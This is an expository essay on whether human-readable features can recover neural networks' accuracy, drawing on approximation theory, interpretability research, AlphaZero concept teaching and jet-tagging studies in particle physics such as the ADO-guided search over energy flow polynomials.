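$$\frac{1}{n} = 0.01 \;\Rightarrow\; n = 100, \qquad\qquad n^{-2/100} = 0.01 \;\Rightarrow\; n = 100^{50} = 10^{100}.$$

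About 100 learned units would do the work of $10^{100}$ fixed functions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The $1/n$ rate comes from random sampling, as in an opinion poll. A function that meets the condition can be written as an average over a huge population of possible units. If we draw $n$ of them at random and average those instead, the expected squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$, however many inputs there are. At least one set of $n$ units must have an error no larger than the expected one, so a network that accurate exists.

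The rate is slow because there are so many possible waves. If a wave can have any of ten frequencies along each of 100 input directions, there are $10^{100}$ different waves. A much shorter fixed list must miss most of them almost entirely. The limit on $C_f$ allows a wave with a frequency of about ten to have a height of about one tenth, so missing it leaves a squared error of about 0.01. A network avoids the problem because each wave varies along only one direction. Once training has found that direction, a modest number of units can reproduce the wave.

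These rates assume that the target function is known. Barron, in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, adds the error of learning the function from $N$ examples and gets a total error of order $C_f\sqrt{(d/N)\log N}$. If we again ignore constants and set $C_f$ to 1, reaching an error of 0.01 with 100 inputs takes about 17 million examples, which is fewer than the number of jets physicists can simulate.

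The theorem is weaker evidence against readable features than the example suggests. The constants can matter a lot, since doubling $C_f$ quadruples the number of units the bound requires. The theorem also shows only that a good network exists, and training may fail to find it. More importantly, the slow rate is for the worst target in a very large class. Real tasks may be much easier, and experts choose features after studying the problem. Jet mass is a good feature because physicists already knew that a top quark has a particular mass.

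Breiman describes a case in which fixed features did well despite a large number of inputs: reading handwritten ZIP code digits from 256-pixel images. A linear rule applied to products of up to four pixel values had an error rate of 4.1%, compared with 5.1% for a neural network that researchers had tailored to the task. There are about 186 million such products, so nobody could follow the whole rule, but that number is tiny compared with the worst case.

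The slow rate also assumes that the features enter only through a weighted sum. Physicists usually feed their observables into a tree or a network, which can combine them in more complicated ways. The theorem compares features that adapt to the data with features fixed in advance, so its lower bound doesn't apply when a computer searches a large family of readable features and picks the best ones after seeing the data.

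### Computation without a part for each concept

Many researchers who study the inside of neural networks assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, the numbers it computes from an input. For example, Arabic text might shift these numbers along one particular line. Researchers have found many such directions. A stronger hypothesis is that everything a network does consists of operations on directions that people could name individually. If so, a long enough list of these directions would describe the network completely.

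The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a reason to doubt this kind of hypothesis in his essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. He rejected the assumption that a system that knows something must contain an explicit representation of it, such as a stored rule. Suppose a chess player moves a knight correctly by consulting an internal statement of how knights move. Something must then apply that statement to the board. If applying it requires another statement, that one must be applied too, and so on without end. So some machinery must eventually produce the right moves without consulting a description of them. Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit.

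AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. When it chooses one move over another, the reason may sometimes be visible in the network's evaluation of the position. In other cases, the search found better positions after the chosen move. The program stores the resulting scores, but it may have no part that represents a reason such as "the king is exposed". Similarly, a bacterium's separate reactions together help it survive and reproduce, although nothing inside it represents that goal.

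If much of a neural network's computation is tacit, a complete list of the network's nameable directions would leave out some of what makes it accurate.

But tacit computation does not rule out a readable description of the whole. People wrote AlphaZero's search procedure and can explain every step of it. Physicists describe some semiconductors in terms of "holes", missing electrons that behave like positively charged particles. A hole summarises how a great many electrons move together and isn't a separate object inside the crystal, yet engineers can design chips with it. A description of this kind can be accurate even if it doesn't match any single part of the system.

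A readable model can match a network's accuracy without sharing its features, so tacit computation is a bigger problem for people who hope to find the missing features by inspecting the network than for people who design features from knowledge of the task. But a short description may still not exist. If the value of a chess position depends on one exact sequence of 20 moves, the shortest accurate explanation may be the sequence itself.

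### Patterns that the network does not use

Even if a network does use nameable features, its activations can also contain patterns that have no effect on its output, and a tool that analyses only the activations may report those patterns.

Suppose a network processes pictures of red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A researcher applies a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a combination of entries from a large learned dictionary and is trained to use as few entries as possible for each picture. A picture needs two entries if colour and shape are stored separately, but only one if each of the four combinations has its own entry. The autoencoder will therefore tend to learn "red square" as a feature, although the network never uses red squares as a category.

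Arithmetic can create a similar problem. Suppose ten units each compute a bent line from an input $x$, and the next layer takes a weighted sum of them that is close to $x^2$. The ten activations can vary in ten independent ways, but the next layer uses only one combination of them. Nothing in the activations singles out that combination, so a researcher who looks only at them may find several plausible patterns and miss the square.

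Some interpretability researchers think these examples prove less than they seem to. Someone who learns that a network distinguishes red squares from blue circles has learned something true about it, even if the network divides the information up differently. Researchers can also change a suspected feature inside the network and see whether the output changes as expected, or check which combinations the later layers use. Opponents reply that the raw activations also contain all the information, yet nobody considers them an explanation. They add that if researchers need the later layers to identify the right features, the activations alone are not enough to identify them.

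The critics are right that describing a network's activations doesn't necessarily describe its method. This matters less for accuracy, because a readable feature that predicts the answer is useful in a readable model whether or not the network uses it. The risk is concluding that such a feature explains the network's advantage when it only describes a pattern in the data.

### Different tasks and different methods

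Networks and people might also represent the world differently because they perform different tasks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that "AI and humans use different representations and perform different tasks."

People write to express something and almost never practise predicting the next word, which is the main training task of language models. A model 1% of the size of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, is better at it than people are. Networks can also predict a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence, which people can't do unaided.

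Networks and people can use different cues even when they perform equally well. Image networks tend to rely more on texture than people do, and may recognise an elephant by its hide instead of its outline. Some have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Networks can also use predictive patterns that people can't see.

The most unusual example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 is 2. A person adds the numbers and subtracts 12 if necessary. The network instead turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using the identity

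$$\cos\big(w(a+b)\big) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, and $w$ sets how far around the circle each step goes. Adding the numbers then means adding two rotations, and a full turn brings the result back to the start, as on a clock. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

Researchers did understand it, however, and described it using only school trigonometry. The elephant's hide and the angler's fingers also have ordinary names. These examples show that networks often use features people wouldn't have chosen, but they can't show that such features lack names, because explaining a difference clearly requires describing it. Protein folding is a better candidate for knowledge that people can't express, but the fact that people can't do the task doesn't show that they could never understand how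 a network does it.

### Three meanings of "cannot be recovered"

Someone who claims that human-readable features cannot recover a network's advantage may mean that the missing features have not been named yet, that they could be named but there are too many of them, or that they are not the kind of thing that can have a name.

A feature that nobody has named yet may be short and easy to understand once someone finds it. The angles that a network uses for modular addition were like this before researchers worked out its method. To show that a missing feature of this kind explains an accuracy gap, researchers need to find a readable feature and check that adding it closes the gap. One success settles the question for that task, but a failed search shows much less because the right feature may lie outside the family that the researchers searched.

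In other cases people could name every feature, but there would be too many to understand together. Nobody can follow a rule that uses 186 million products of four pixel values, even though each product is easy to explain. A dictionary with one feature for each training example would have the same problem. The relevant evidence is the number of readable features a model needs to reach the network's score. Breiman's argument for using thousands of features and Barron's theorem are both relevant here, but neither implies that any individual feature is impossible to understand.

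The claim that some of what a network computes cannot be named is the most radical and the hardest to test. When researchers repeatedly fail to name something, they may just not have found the right name yet. Interpretability researchers have disagreed about whether any experiment could distinguish a network with unfamiliar features from one with no separate features. If researchers traced a network's workings from input to output and found no part that stood for a concept, that would be good evidence for the claim. A readable model built without using the network's internals might still match its accuracy, so researchers would also have to show that no manageable set of readable features comes close.

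## The view that the network can be used to find the missing features

Supporters of a third position accept that networks often beat models built on features people have chosen, but they expect that the lead commonly comes from understandable features that nobody has named yet. They think a trained network can help people find those features. Wetzel and colleagues similarly describe interpretation as translating machine-learned concepts into human language, and expect it to give scientists concepts they would not have discovered alone.

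Faucett and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. Physicists first train a deep network to estimate how much accuracy the low-level input allows. They then search for a small set of readable observables that reproduces the network's decisions. If the search fails, Faucett and colleagues think it is more likely that physicists need a better list of candidate observables than that the network has found something new. This makes the position hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any failure on the list.

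### Average decision ordering

The search needs a measure of how similar two classifiers' decisions are, and comparing their AUCs isn't enough. Suppose a network ranks two W jets and two ordinary jets, from most to least W-like, as W1, O1, W2, O2, and a readable model ranks them as W2, O1, W1, O2. Each model puts the W jet first in three of the four pairs of a W jet and an ordinary jet, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But they give the same order only for the two pairs that contain O2.

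The average decision ordering (ADO) is the share of signal and background pairs that two classifiers rank in the same order, which is 0.5 in this example. For classifiers $f$ and $g$, Faucett and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ADO}[f,g] = \int dx\,dx'\;p_{\mathrm{sig}}(x)\,p_{\mathrm{bkg}}(x')\,\Theta\Big(\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)\big(g(x)-g(x')\big)\Big).$$

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for AUC. The product inside $\Theta$ is positive if both classifiers score the signal case $x$ above the background case $x'$, or if both score it below. Unlike AUC, which compares one classifier with the truth, ADO compares two classifiers with each other, so two that make exactly the same mistakes have an ADO of 1.

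ADO depends only on the order of the scores. If a classifier's scores are all positive, doubling or squaring them doesn't change its ADO with any other classifier. This is appropriate because a user can adjust the threshold to make the same decisions as before. An ADO of 0 means one classifier ranks every pair in the reverse order of the other. Reversing one of the rankings would make them identical, so Faucett and colleagues replace any ADO below 0.5 with one minus that value.

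### The search loop

The search starts with a trained network, which stays fixed throughout, and a large family of candidate observables. It then repeats four steps:

1. Train a small neural network on the observables chosen so far, using the true labels. This is the current readable model.
2. Collect the pairs of signal and background jets that the readable model and the fixed network rank in opposite orders. Call this set $X_n$, where $n$ is the number of observables chosen so far.
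3. Calculate every candidate's ADO with the fixed network on the pairs in $X_n$ only, and choose the candidate with the highest value:

$$\mathrm{HL}_{n+1} = \underset{\mathrm{HL}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathrm{ADO}[\text{network},\mathrm{HL}]_{X_n}.$$

4. Add that observable to the list and return to the first step, until the two models agree as closely as desired.

If the list starts empty, the first observable is the one that agrees best with the network on all pairs. Restricting later comparisons to $X_n$ keeps the search from choosing the same information again. For instance, a second observable closely related to jet mass might agree well with the network overall but would do little to correct the pairs that jet mass gets wrong.

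The fixed network affects only the choice of observables. The readable model doesn't train on the network's outputs or use its internal activations. The search therefore doesn't require deciding which patterns inside a network are real features, but it can't show that the network computes the chosen observables.

### Energy flow polynomials

For jets, Faucett and colleagues took their candidates from the energy flow polynomials (EFPs). Each EFP corresponds to a graph, a set of dots with lines between some of them. Every dot stands for a sum over the particles in the jet, or over the cells of a jet image, weighted by their share of the momentum. Every line multiplies the terms by the angular distance between two particles. For a graph $G$ with $N$ dots,

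$$\mathrm{EFP}_G = \sum_{a_1}\cdots\sum_{a_N} z_{a_1}^{\kappa}\cdots z_{a_N}^{\kappa}\prod_{(k,l)\in G}\theta_{a_k a_l}^{\,\beta},$$

where $z_a$ is the share of the jet's transverse momentum that particle $a$ carries and $\theta_{ab}$ is the angular distance between particles $a$ and $b$. The exponent $\kappa$ sets how much energetic particles count, and $\beta$ sets how much wide angles count.

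The smallest graph with a line has two dots. Take a jet of two particles that carry 0.6 and 0.4 of the momentum and lie 0.5 apart, and set both exponents to 1. The terms that pair a particle with itself are zero because the distance is zero, which leaves

$$\sum_a\sum_b z_a z_b\,\theta_{ab} = (0.6)(0.4)(0.5) + (0.4)(0.6)(0.5) = 0.24.$$

If the first particle splits into two equal halves that travel in the same direction, each half contributes half as much as the original, so the total with $\kappa = 1$ is still 0.24. With $\kappa = 2$, the value falls from 0.0576 to 0.0288, because the squares of the two halves add up to half the square of the whole. EFPs with $\kappa = 1$ are IRC-safe, but those with other values of $\kappa$ generally are not.

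Several familiar quantities belong to this extended family. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the two-dot graph is approximately proportional to the square of the ratio of the jet's mass to its transverse momentum. A single dot with $\kappa = 0$ counts the particles, because each one contributes 1.

The shape of the graph determines how many separate directions a jet must have before the EFP is above zero. If two connected dots stand for particles in the same direction, the distance between them is zero and the whole term vanishes, so a triangle of three dots needs three directions. The required number of directions is the graph's chromatic number, which is the smallest number of colours needed to paint the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Each colour corresponds to a direction.

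Faucett and colleagues combined 509 graphs of up to eight lines with five values of $\kappa$ and three of $\beta$. After they removed duplicates, 7,545 candidates remained.

### One more observable for W bosons

Faucett and colleagues tested the search on the W-boson task, in which the network using jet images was slightly more accurate than a network using six standard observables. They used five million simulated jets, half of them from W bosons. Jet mass was the strongest of the six observables, with an AUC of 0.898 by itself. The other five, which describe how the energy clusters inside the jet, had AUCs from 0.604 to 0.807.

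The search needed only one step to close the gap:

| Model | AUC | ADO with the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard observables | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| Six standard observables and one chosen EFP | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| Jet mass, transverse momentum and 486 EFPs | 0.9535 | 0.978 |
| Image network | 0.9531 | 1 |

The uncertainties on these AUCs are 0.0002 or 0.0003, so the model with seven observables matches the image network. The model with 488 inputs scores slightly higher than the image network, which suggests that the EFPs contain essentially all the information the network uses for this task. However, the 488-input model is much harder to understand than the model with seven observables.

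The chosen observable is

$$\sum_{a,b,c,d} (z_a z_b z_c z_d)^2\,\sqrt{\theta_{ad}\,\theta_{bc}\,\theta_{ab}\,\theta_{ac}}.$$

The observable's graph is a triangle with a fourth dot attached to one corner. The fourth dot can share a direction with either of the other two corners, so the observable is above zero only if the jet has at least three directions. An ideal W jet has exactly two, so its value would be zero. The observable therefore measures how far a jet departs from a clean two-pronged shape.

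The observable's exponents give more weight to energetic particles and small angles. Because the momentum shares are squared, a particle with half of the momentum counts 25 times as much as one with a tenth, instead of five times as much, as in an IRC-safe observable. The distance between particles enters as a square root, so a pair 0.01 apart contributes a tenth as much as a pair 1 apart, instead of a hundredth. Physicists had hardly studied observables with $\kappa = 2$, except for the sum of the squared shares without any angles, which ranked 5,610th among the candidates.

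### Why particle count does nearly as well

The particle count was third on the list of 7,545. Its ADO with the image network on the disputed pairs was 0.6205, almost the same as the first-ranked entry's 0.6207. Adding the particle count to the six standard observables gave an AUC of 0.9525.

Faucett and colleagues tentatively suggest that the four-dot EFP sharpens the model's description of the signal, the two-pronged W jets, while the particle count sharpens its description of the background, which consists of quark and gluon jets. The particle count helps because gluon jets contain more particles. Either improvement moves the boundary between signal and background in a similar way.

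This result weakens the claim that the network led physicists to a new concept. Physicists knew about the particle count long before the study, and it closes about 0.0021 of the 0.0027 gap, so most of the network's advantage came from information that the six chosen observables left out. The search still showed which kind of information was missing, because IRC-safe candidates barely helped. The best-ranked one raised the AUC only to 0.9507.

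A short IRC-unsafe formula can produce nearly the same rankings as the image network by a different calculation, so the success of IRC-unsafe observables doesn't mean that the network counts particles. Networks of this type are formally IRC-safe. Faucett and colleagues note that reproducing one with IRC-safe EFPs could in principle take graphs with 1,024 dots, one for each pixel in the image.

### Equal accuracy with different decisions

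Adding the seventh observable closed the gap in AUC but left the ADO at 0.971, so the image network and the readable model still rank about 2.9% of pairs differently.

Together, AUC and ADO show how often each classifier is right when the two rank a pair in opposite orders. Exactly one of them is right on each such pair, so the difference between their AUCs is the share of all pairs that only the first ranks correctly, minus the share that only the second does. With the six standard observables, these two shares add up to 2.9% and differ by 0.27%, so the image network alone is right on about 1.6% of all pairs and the readable model alone on about 1.3%. The network is therefore right in about 55% of the disagreements. With the seventh observable, the difference falls to 0.03% and each model is right in about half.

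Faucett and colleagues interpret the remaining disagreement as a sign of information that the readable model doesn't capture. They may be right, but disagreement can have other causes. Two copies of the same network also disagree somewhat if their training starts from different random numbers, and their rate of disagreement would be a useful baseline for the 2.9%. The model with 488 inputs disagrees with the image network on 2.2% of pairs even though its AUC is slightly higher, so at least some of the disagreements are mistakes by the image network. The seven observables can replace the network if only accuracy matters, but they don't fully reproduce what it does.

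### Building a model almost from scratch

Physicists had spent years developing the six standard observables, and few other fields could start from such a list. Faucett and colleagues therefore repeated the search starting with only jet mass and transverse momentum. They kept these two because EFPs use shares of momentum, so they can't measure the jet's mass in units of energy.

| Added observable | AUC after adding it |
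|---|---|
| None (mass and transverse momentum only) | 0.9119 |
| EFP that stresses energetic particles at small angles | 0.9382 |
| EFP that stresses low-energy particles at wide angles | 0.9458 |
| Particle count | 0.9476 |
| IRC-safe EFP that needs two directions | 0.9487 |
| Sum of the inverse momentum shares | 0.9504 |
| IRC-safe EFP that needs four directions | 0.9523 |
| EFP that weights particles by inverse momentum share | 0.9528 |

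After five additions the model matched the six standard observables, and after seven it matched the image network. Its ADO with the network was 0.974. The search had no information about the ratios of energy correlations that physicists had designed for this task, and it chose a very different list of features.

The first three EFPs are all IRC-unsafe, which surprised Faucett and colleagues. One explanation is that such observables are more useful for W bosons than physicists had assumed. Another is that the family contained four times as many IRC-unsafe candidates as IRC-safe ones, so some were likely to come first by chance. Some IRC-safe candidates ranked only slightly lower.

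Faucett and colleagues also tried a more exhaustive search, in which they trained a new model with each candidate before choosing one. This was so slow that they had to reduce the candidates to 486. It needed six EFPs instead of seven, but the guided search finished before this one had chosen its first.

### Why the true labels are a worse guide

Faucett and colleagues also tried the search without a network, using the true labels of the simulated jets. They collected the pairs that the readable model ranked incorrectly and chose the observable that ranked the most of them correctly. The first observable chosen this way gave a higher AUC than the network-guided choice, but after seven additions the model's AUC had still not risen above 0.951.

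But some mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose that 80% of jets with one appearance are W jets, compared with 20% of equally common jets with another appearance. The best rule ranks the first appearance above the second. Yet among pairs of a W jet and a non-W jet that differ in appearance, the W jet has the less W-like appearance in one pair out of 17. Judged by the labels, the rule gets these pairs wrong, although reversing the order would produce 16 times as many mistakes.

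A search guided by labels keeps selecting such pairs, although no correction exists. A network that has learned the 80% and 20% ranks the two appearances in the best order, so once the readable model does the same, these pairs are not in the disputed set. In the W-boson data, the figures above imply that the image network also misranks about two thirds of the pairs that the six standard observables misrank. The network-guided search excludes those pairs, which a label-guided search would include.

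The network therefore sets a target score and also shows which mistakes are worth trying to correct. This works only if the network is close to the best possible classifier, because the search will also favor features that reproduce the network's errors.

### What the search can miss, and its later uses

The loop adds one observable at a time, so it can miss two observables that are weak separately but strong together. It also can't create combinations outside the family. For example, one of the standard observables divides the triangle EFP by the cube of the two-dot EFP, and the loop could have picked this ratio only if someone had included it among the candidates. Faucett and colleagues accept the first limitation because they want each observable to mean something on its own, although it's unclear whether people can understand a four-dot EFP.

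Physicists have since used the same search on other tasks. *Learning to Identify Electrons* (2020) used an image network as the guide and again searched for EFPs that matched its decisions on disputed pairs. In *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets* (2022), the guide took a list of particles instead of an image. Related work covers jets with up to eight prongs. Psychologists have also used networks in a similar way to improve theories of human decisions.

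More recent work searches for new formulas instead of choosing from a fixed list of candidates. Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI-Driven Discovery of Information-Efficient Collider Observables for Interference Measurements*, studied how to measure a hypothetical interaction between the Higgs boson and the Z boson. A language model proposed and revised formulas built from measurable angles, energies and momenta. To guide the search, Lin and Liu used theory to calculate a quantity called the score for each simulated collision. The score is how quickly the logarithm of the collision's probability changes as the interaction becomes stronger. It is the best single number for measuring a weak interaction, much as the likelihood ratio is the best for telling two classes apart. Because the score is calculated rather than learned, it has no errors from training.

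Lin and Liu measured how much of the available information about the interaction each formula kept. In one process, the best simple formula based on an angle kept 5.9%, and the best new one kept 10.2%. In another, the share rose from 0.023% to 1.9%. The search also recovered the angular patterns that theorists expect from this interaction, although nobody had built them in. But even the best formula lost about 90% of the information, and the simulations left out detector effects and background processes.

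### New words for machine concepts

Particle physicists can search for missing features because they already have a way to describe candidates. They understand momentum shares and angles, and energy flow polynomials (EFPs) combine these systematically. No comparable family of features exists for the tone of an essay or the safety of a king in chess.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words in such cases. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. For instance, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, because the familiar word encourages people to assume that the unit responds to what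 they mean by sentiment.

They argue that a useful word also has the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around one table would almost never apply, and a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. Similarly, they consider a complete description of a network's calculations too detailed and a test of its outputs alone too general.

As a first test, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. For each new word, they adjusted only its numbers, using pairs of better and worse answers to requests that contained it. With one of these words in the request, Gemma kept to a requested length, which it had failed to do in their tests. Another made its answers more varied. When they asked the ordinary model to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or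 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of being right. With the new word, it needed far fewer guesses.

Both of these words convey a human concept to the model. The third position needs words that convey the model's concepts to people, and only one of Hewitt and colleagues' experiments attempted this. They trained a word for "good" on Gemma's own ratings of its answers. When they asked for an extremely good answer in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were extremely "not good". A request for a bad tiramisu recipe produced a refusal, and refusals were often among the answers that Gemma rated lowest. This reveals something about the model's standards, but ordinary English can already express it.

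Hewitt and colleagues discuss the objection that existing words are enough because people can always combine them into longer descriptions. They agree that this may be possible but say the descriptions could be too clumsy to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they could not easily form "houseboat". Since Hewitt and colleagues accept that some description may exist, the disagreement is partly about length.

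A new word for something a network responds to becomes useful for a human-readable model once people can apply the word themselves, either by following a rule or by learning from examples. Until then, the word doesn't give them a human-readable feature, because they still need the network to recognise what it names.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess can be used to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts from examples. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that researchers can read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although the program never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked instead for concepts that people don't already have.

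They began with positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play the program chose with worse lines it had considered. They then searched for a candidate concept, meaning a direction in the network's activations that used as few units as possible and along which the chosen line scored higher at every step.

Schut and colleagues kept only candidate concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether this student found better moves in other such positions. They removed 97.6% of the candidates because they could not find a suitable student that still lacked the concept. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether they could reconstruct its direction more accurately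 from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in games between grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Passing this test shows that a pattern is less typical of human games, although a grandmaster might still understand it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

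| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. Although the detour appeared to waste a move, the pawn's advance left the opponent's king exposed. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's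 solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one measurement, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. All four players studied AlphaZero's solutions, so the experiment can't distinguish learning a specific concept from learning to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues consider the second explanation less likely for players who routinely look for unusual ideas, but they don't rule it out.

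The experiment also did not require anyone to put a concept into words, because Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through examples. They acknowledge that their own descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. They could relate the concept in the bishop puzzle to known ideas, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, but they struggled to say exactly what the puzzles illustrating it had in common. The grandmasters may have learned to recognise this concept, but a programmer could not add it to a readable chess program, because nobody has written down a rule for computing it.

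## Particle physics: how much accuracy readable observables keep

Jets allow a more direct test than chess because physicists can write down how to compute every observable they use. If a finite list of observables contains the information a network uses, a model given only those observables should match the network's score. Physicists have run versions of this test since 2014, and the results range from a near tie to a gap of 15 percentage points.

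### From shallow networks to the 2019 comparison

The first neural networks in particle physics had few layers and did badly on low-level input. According to the review *Deep Learning and its Application to LHC Physics* (2018), physicists had to condense the data into high-level features first. *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning* (Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson, 2014) found that deeper networks could do without this step when classifying whole simulated collisions rather than single jets. A deep network that received only the energies and momenta of the detected objects beat shallow networks that used the physicists' features.

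Adding those features to the deep network's input did not improve its performance further, and Baldi and colleagues concluded that the network had discovered their content by itself. *Deep Extreme Feature Extraction* (2016) objects that a network could score the same with and without the features even if it failed to fully exploit either kind of input. The objection is fair, because equal scores show only that this network could not make use of the features, not that it had already learned everything in them.

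For jets, the reference point became *The Machine Learning Landscape of Top Taggers*, whose taggers trained on 1.2 million simulated jets. Besides the linear classifier on energy flow polynomials (EFPs), it included a small neural network that used only N-subjettiness values, jet mass and transverse momentum. These are some of the results:

| Tagger | Input | AUC | Background rejection at 30% signal efficiency |
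|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | EFPs | 0.980 | 384 |
| Small network | N-subjettiness, mass, momentum | 0.981 | 867 |
| Particle Flow Network | List of particles | 0.982 | 891 |
| ResNeXt | Jet image | 0.984 | 1,122 |
| ParticleNet | List of particles | 0.985 | 1,298 |

The N-subjettiness network performed nearly as well as the Particle Flow Network, which adds up a learned description of each particle. It let through 1.5 times as much background as ParticleNet, which also learns from how neighbouring particles relate, and less than half as much as the linear classifier. The N-subjettiness network and the linear classifier both used readable inputs, but not the same ones, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the network's stronger rule for combining them.

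Even ParticleNet did not use all the information in a jet. When the physicists fed the outputs of nearly all the taggers into another network, its rejection was 1,368 in one version and 1,549 in another, with uncertainties of 140 and 208 respectively. A readable model that matched the best single network might therefore still miss some of that information.

### Jets with up to eight prongs

Most such comparisons involved jets with two or three prongs. Lu, Romero and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Extreme Jet Substructure*, studied jets with up to eight, as in a jet that contains two top quarks and a Higgs boson. They simulated about 108,000 jets in seven equally common classes. Five classes had one, two, three, six and eight prongs respectively, and the other two both had four, from W bosons in one class and Higgs bosons in the other. The researchers discarded jets until every class had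 the same distribution of mass and momentum, so that neither quantity alone could identify the class.

The readable model was a network that used the jet mass and 135 N-subjettiness values, with N from 1 to 45 and three ways of weighting the angles. It classified 86.90% of jets correctly, compared with 89.19% for a Particle Flow Network and 91.27% for a transformer. Each figure has an uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

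Lu and colleagues then looked for the missing observables. They could not use the search that Faucett and colleagues had applied to W bosons, because it relies on pairs of signal and background jets and so works for only two classes. Instead, they added 162 EFPs and the particle count at once. The resulting 299 observables reached 89.23%, matching the Particle Flow Network.

To shorten the list, they multiplied each observable by an adjustable number $g_i$ and trained the network to minimise

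$$L = -\log p(\text{correct class}) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{299} |g_i|.$$

The first term is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The second penalizes the multipliers, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Training shrinks a multiplier towards zero unless its observable improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Only 31 observables remained: the jet mass, the particle count, 15 N-subjettiness values and 14 EFPs. A new network trained on these 31 reached 89.11%, so the other 268 had added almost nothing. Lu and colleagues note that EFPs overlap heavily, and that slightly different settings would probably have produced a different list.

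Classification with the 31 observables is about two percentage points less accurate than with the transformer and produces about 25% more errors. If the transformer stands in for the best achievable model, the observables capture 97% of the possible improvement over guessing among the seven classes.

This near match may depend on the study's design. Each class had only about 12,400 training jets, which is very few for a transformer, so a larger sample might widen the gap. Lu and colleagues also used only EFPs with at most five lines and IRC-safe momentum weights, because EFPs take a lot of computation. Including more EFPs might narrow the gap.

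The models again reached similar accuracy by different methods. Lu and colleagues simulated four-prong jets from Higgs bosons whose mass they set to that of a W boson. The two networks that used low-level input mostly classified these jets as three-prong, while the network that used 31 observables mostly divided them between three-prong jets and four-prong jets from W bosons. All of the models had evidently learned more than how to count prongs.

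### Top jets at two resolutions

Furuichi and colleagues came closer to matching a neural network's accuracy, using a list of observables designed for one task. They kept only jets with masses between 150 and 200 GeV, so the mass alone could not identify a top quark. They also blurred every jet to an angular resolution of 0.1, roughly that of a hadronic calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures particles such as protons and neutrons. Because they had only about 380,000 training jets per class, they used a Particle Transformer with half the usual width and number of attention blocks.

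They then repeated the comparison at a resolution of 0.025. The table below gives scores averaged over ten trainings, using the better set where Furuichi and colleagues trained two sets of transformers.

| Simulator and resolution | AUC, readable observables | AUC, Particle Transformer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 0.1 | 0.9396 | 0.9425 | 0.0029 |
| Herwig, 0.1 | 0.9240 | 0.9266 | 0.0026 |
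| Pythia, 0.025 | 0.9467 | 0.9498 | 0.0031 |
| Herwig, 0.025 | 0.9313 | 0.9348 | 0.0035 |

At the coarse resolution, the readable model let through about 10% more of Pythia's background jets when both models kept half of the top jets. To test whether such differences were real, Furuichi and colleagues divided each by the combined spread of the two models' scores across trainings. The AUC differences came to 2.8 standard deviations for Pythia and 2.6 for Herwig, and no measure reached 3. They conclude that the two models are comparable, but chance rarely produces a difference of 2.8 standard deviations, so the result is better read as weak evidence for a small gap. With a third simulator, Vincia, the readable model was slightly ahead, at 0.960 against 0.959.

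Furuichi and colleagues built up the list of observables in stages. With basic kinematics and energy correlations, the rejection of Pythia's background at 30% signal efficiency was 276. Adding the momenta of the individual prongs raised it to 316, adding particle counts and measures of the jet's shape raised it to 341, and adding the number of particles inside each prong raised it to 343. The transformer reached 372. Further changes to the readable model, including extra layers, did not close the gap. Furuichi and colleagues suspect that Pythia's jets have some feature that their list omits and Herwig's jets lack.

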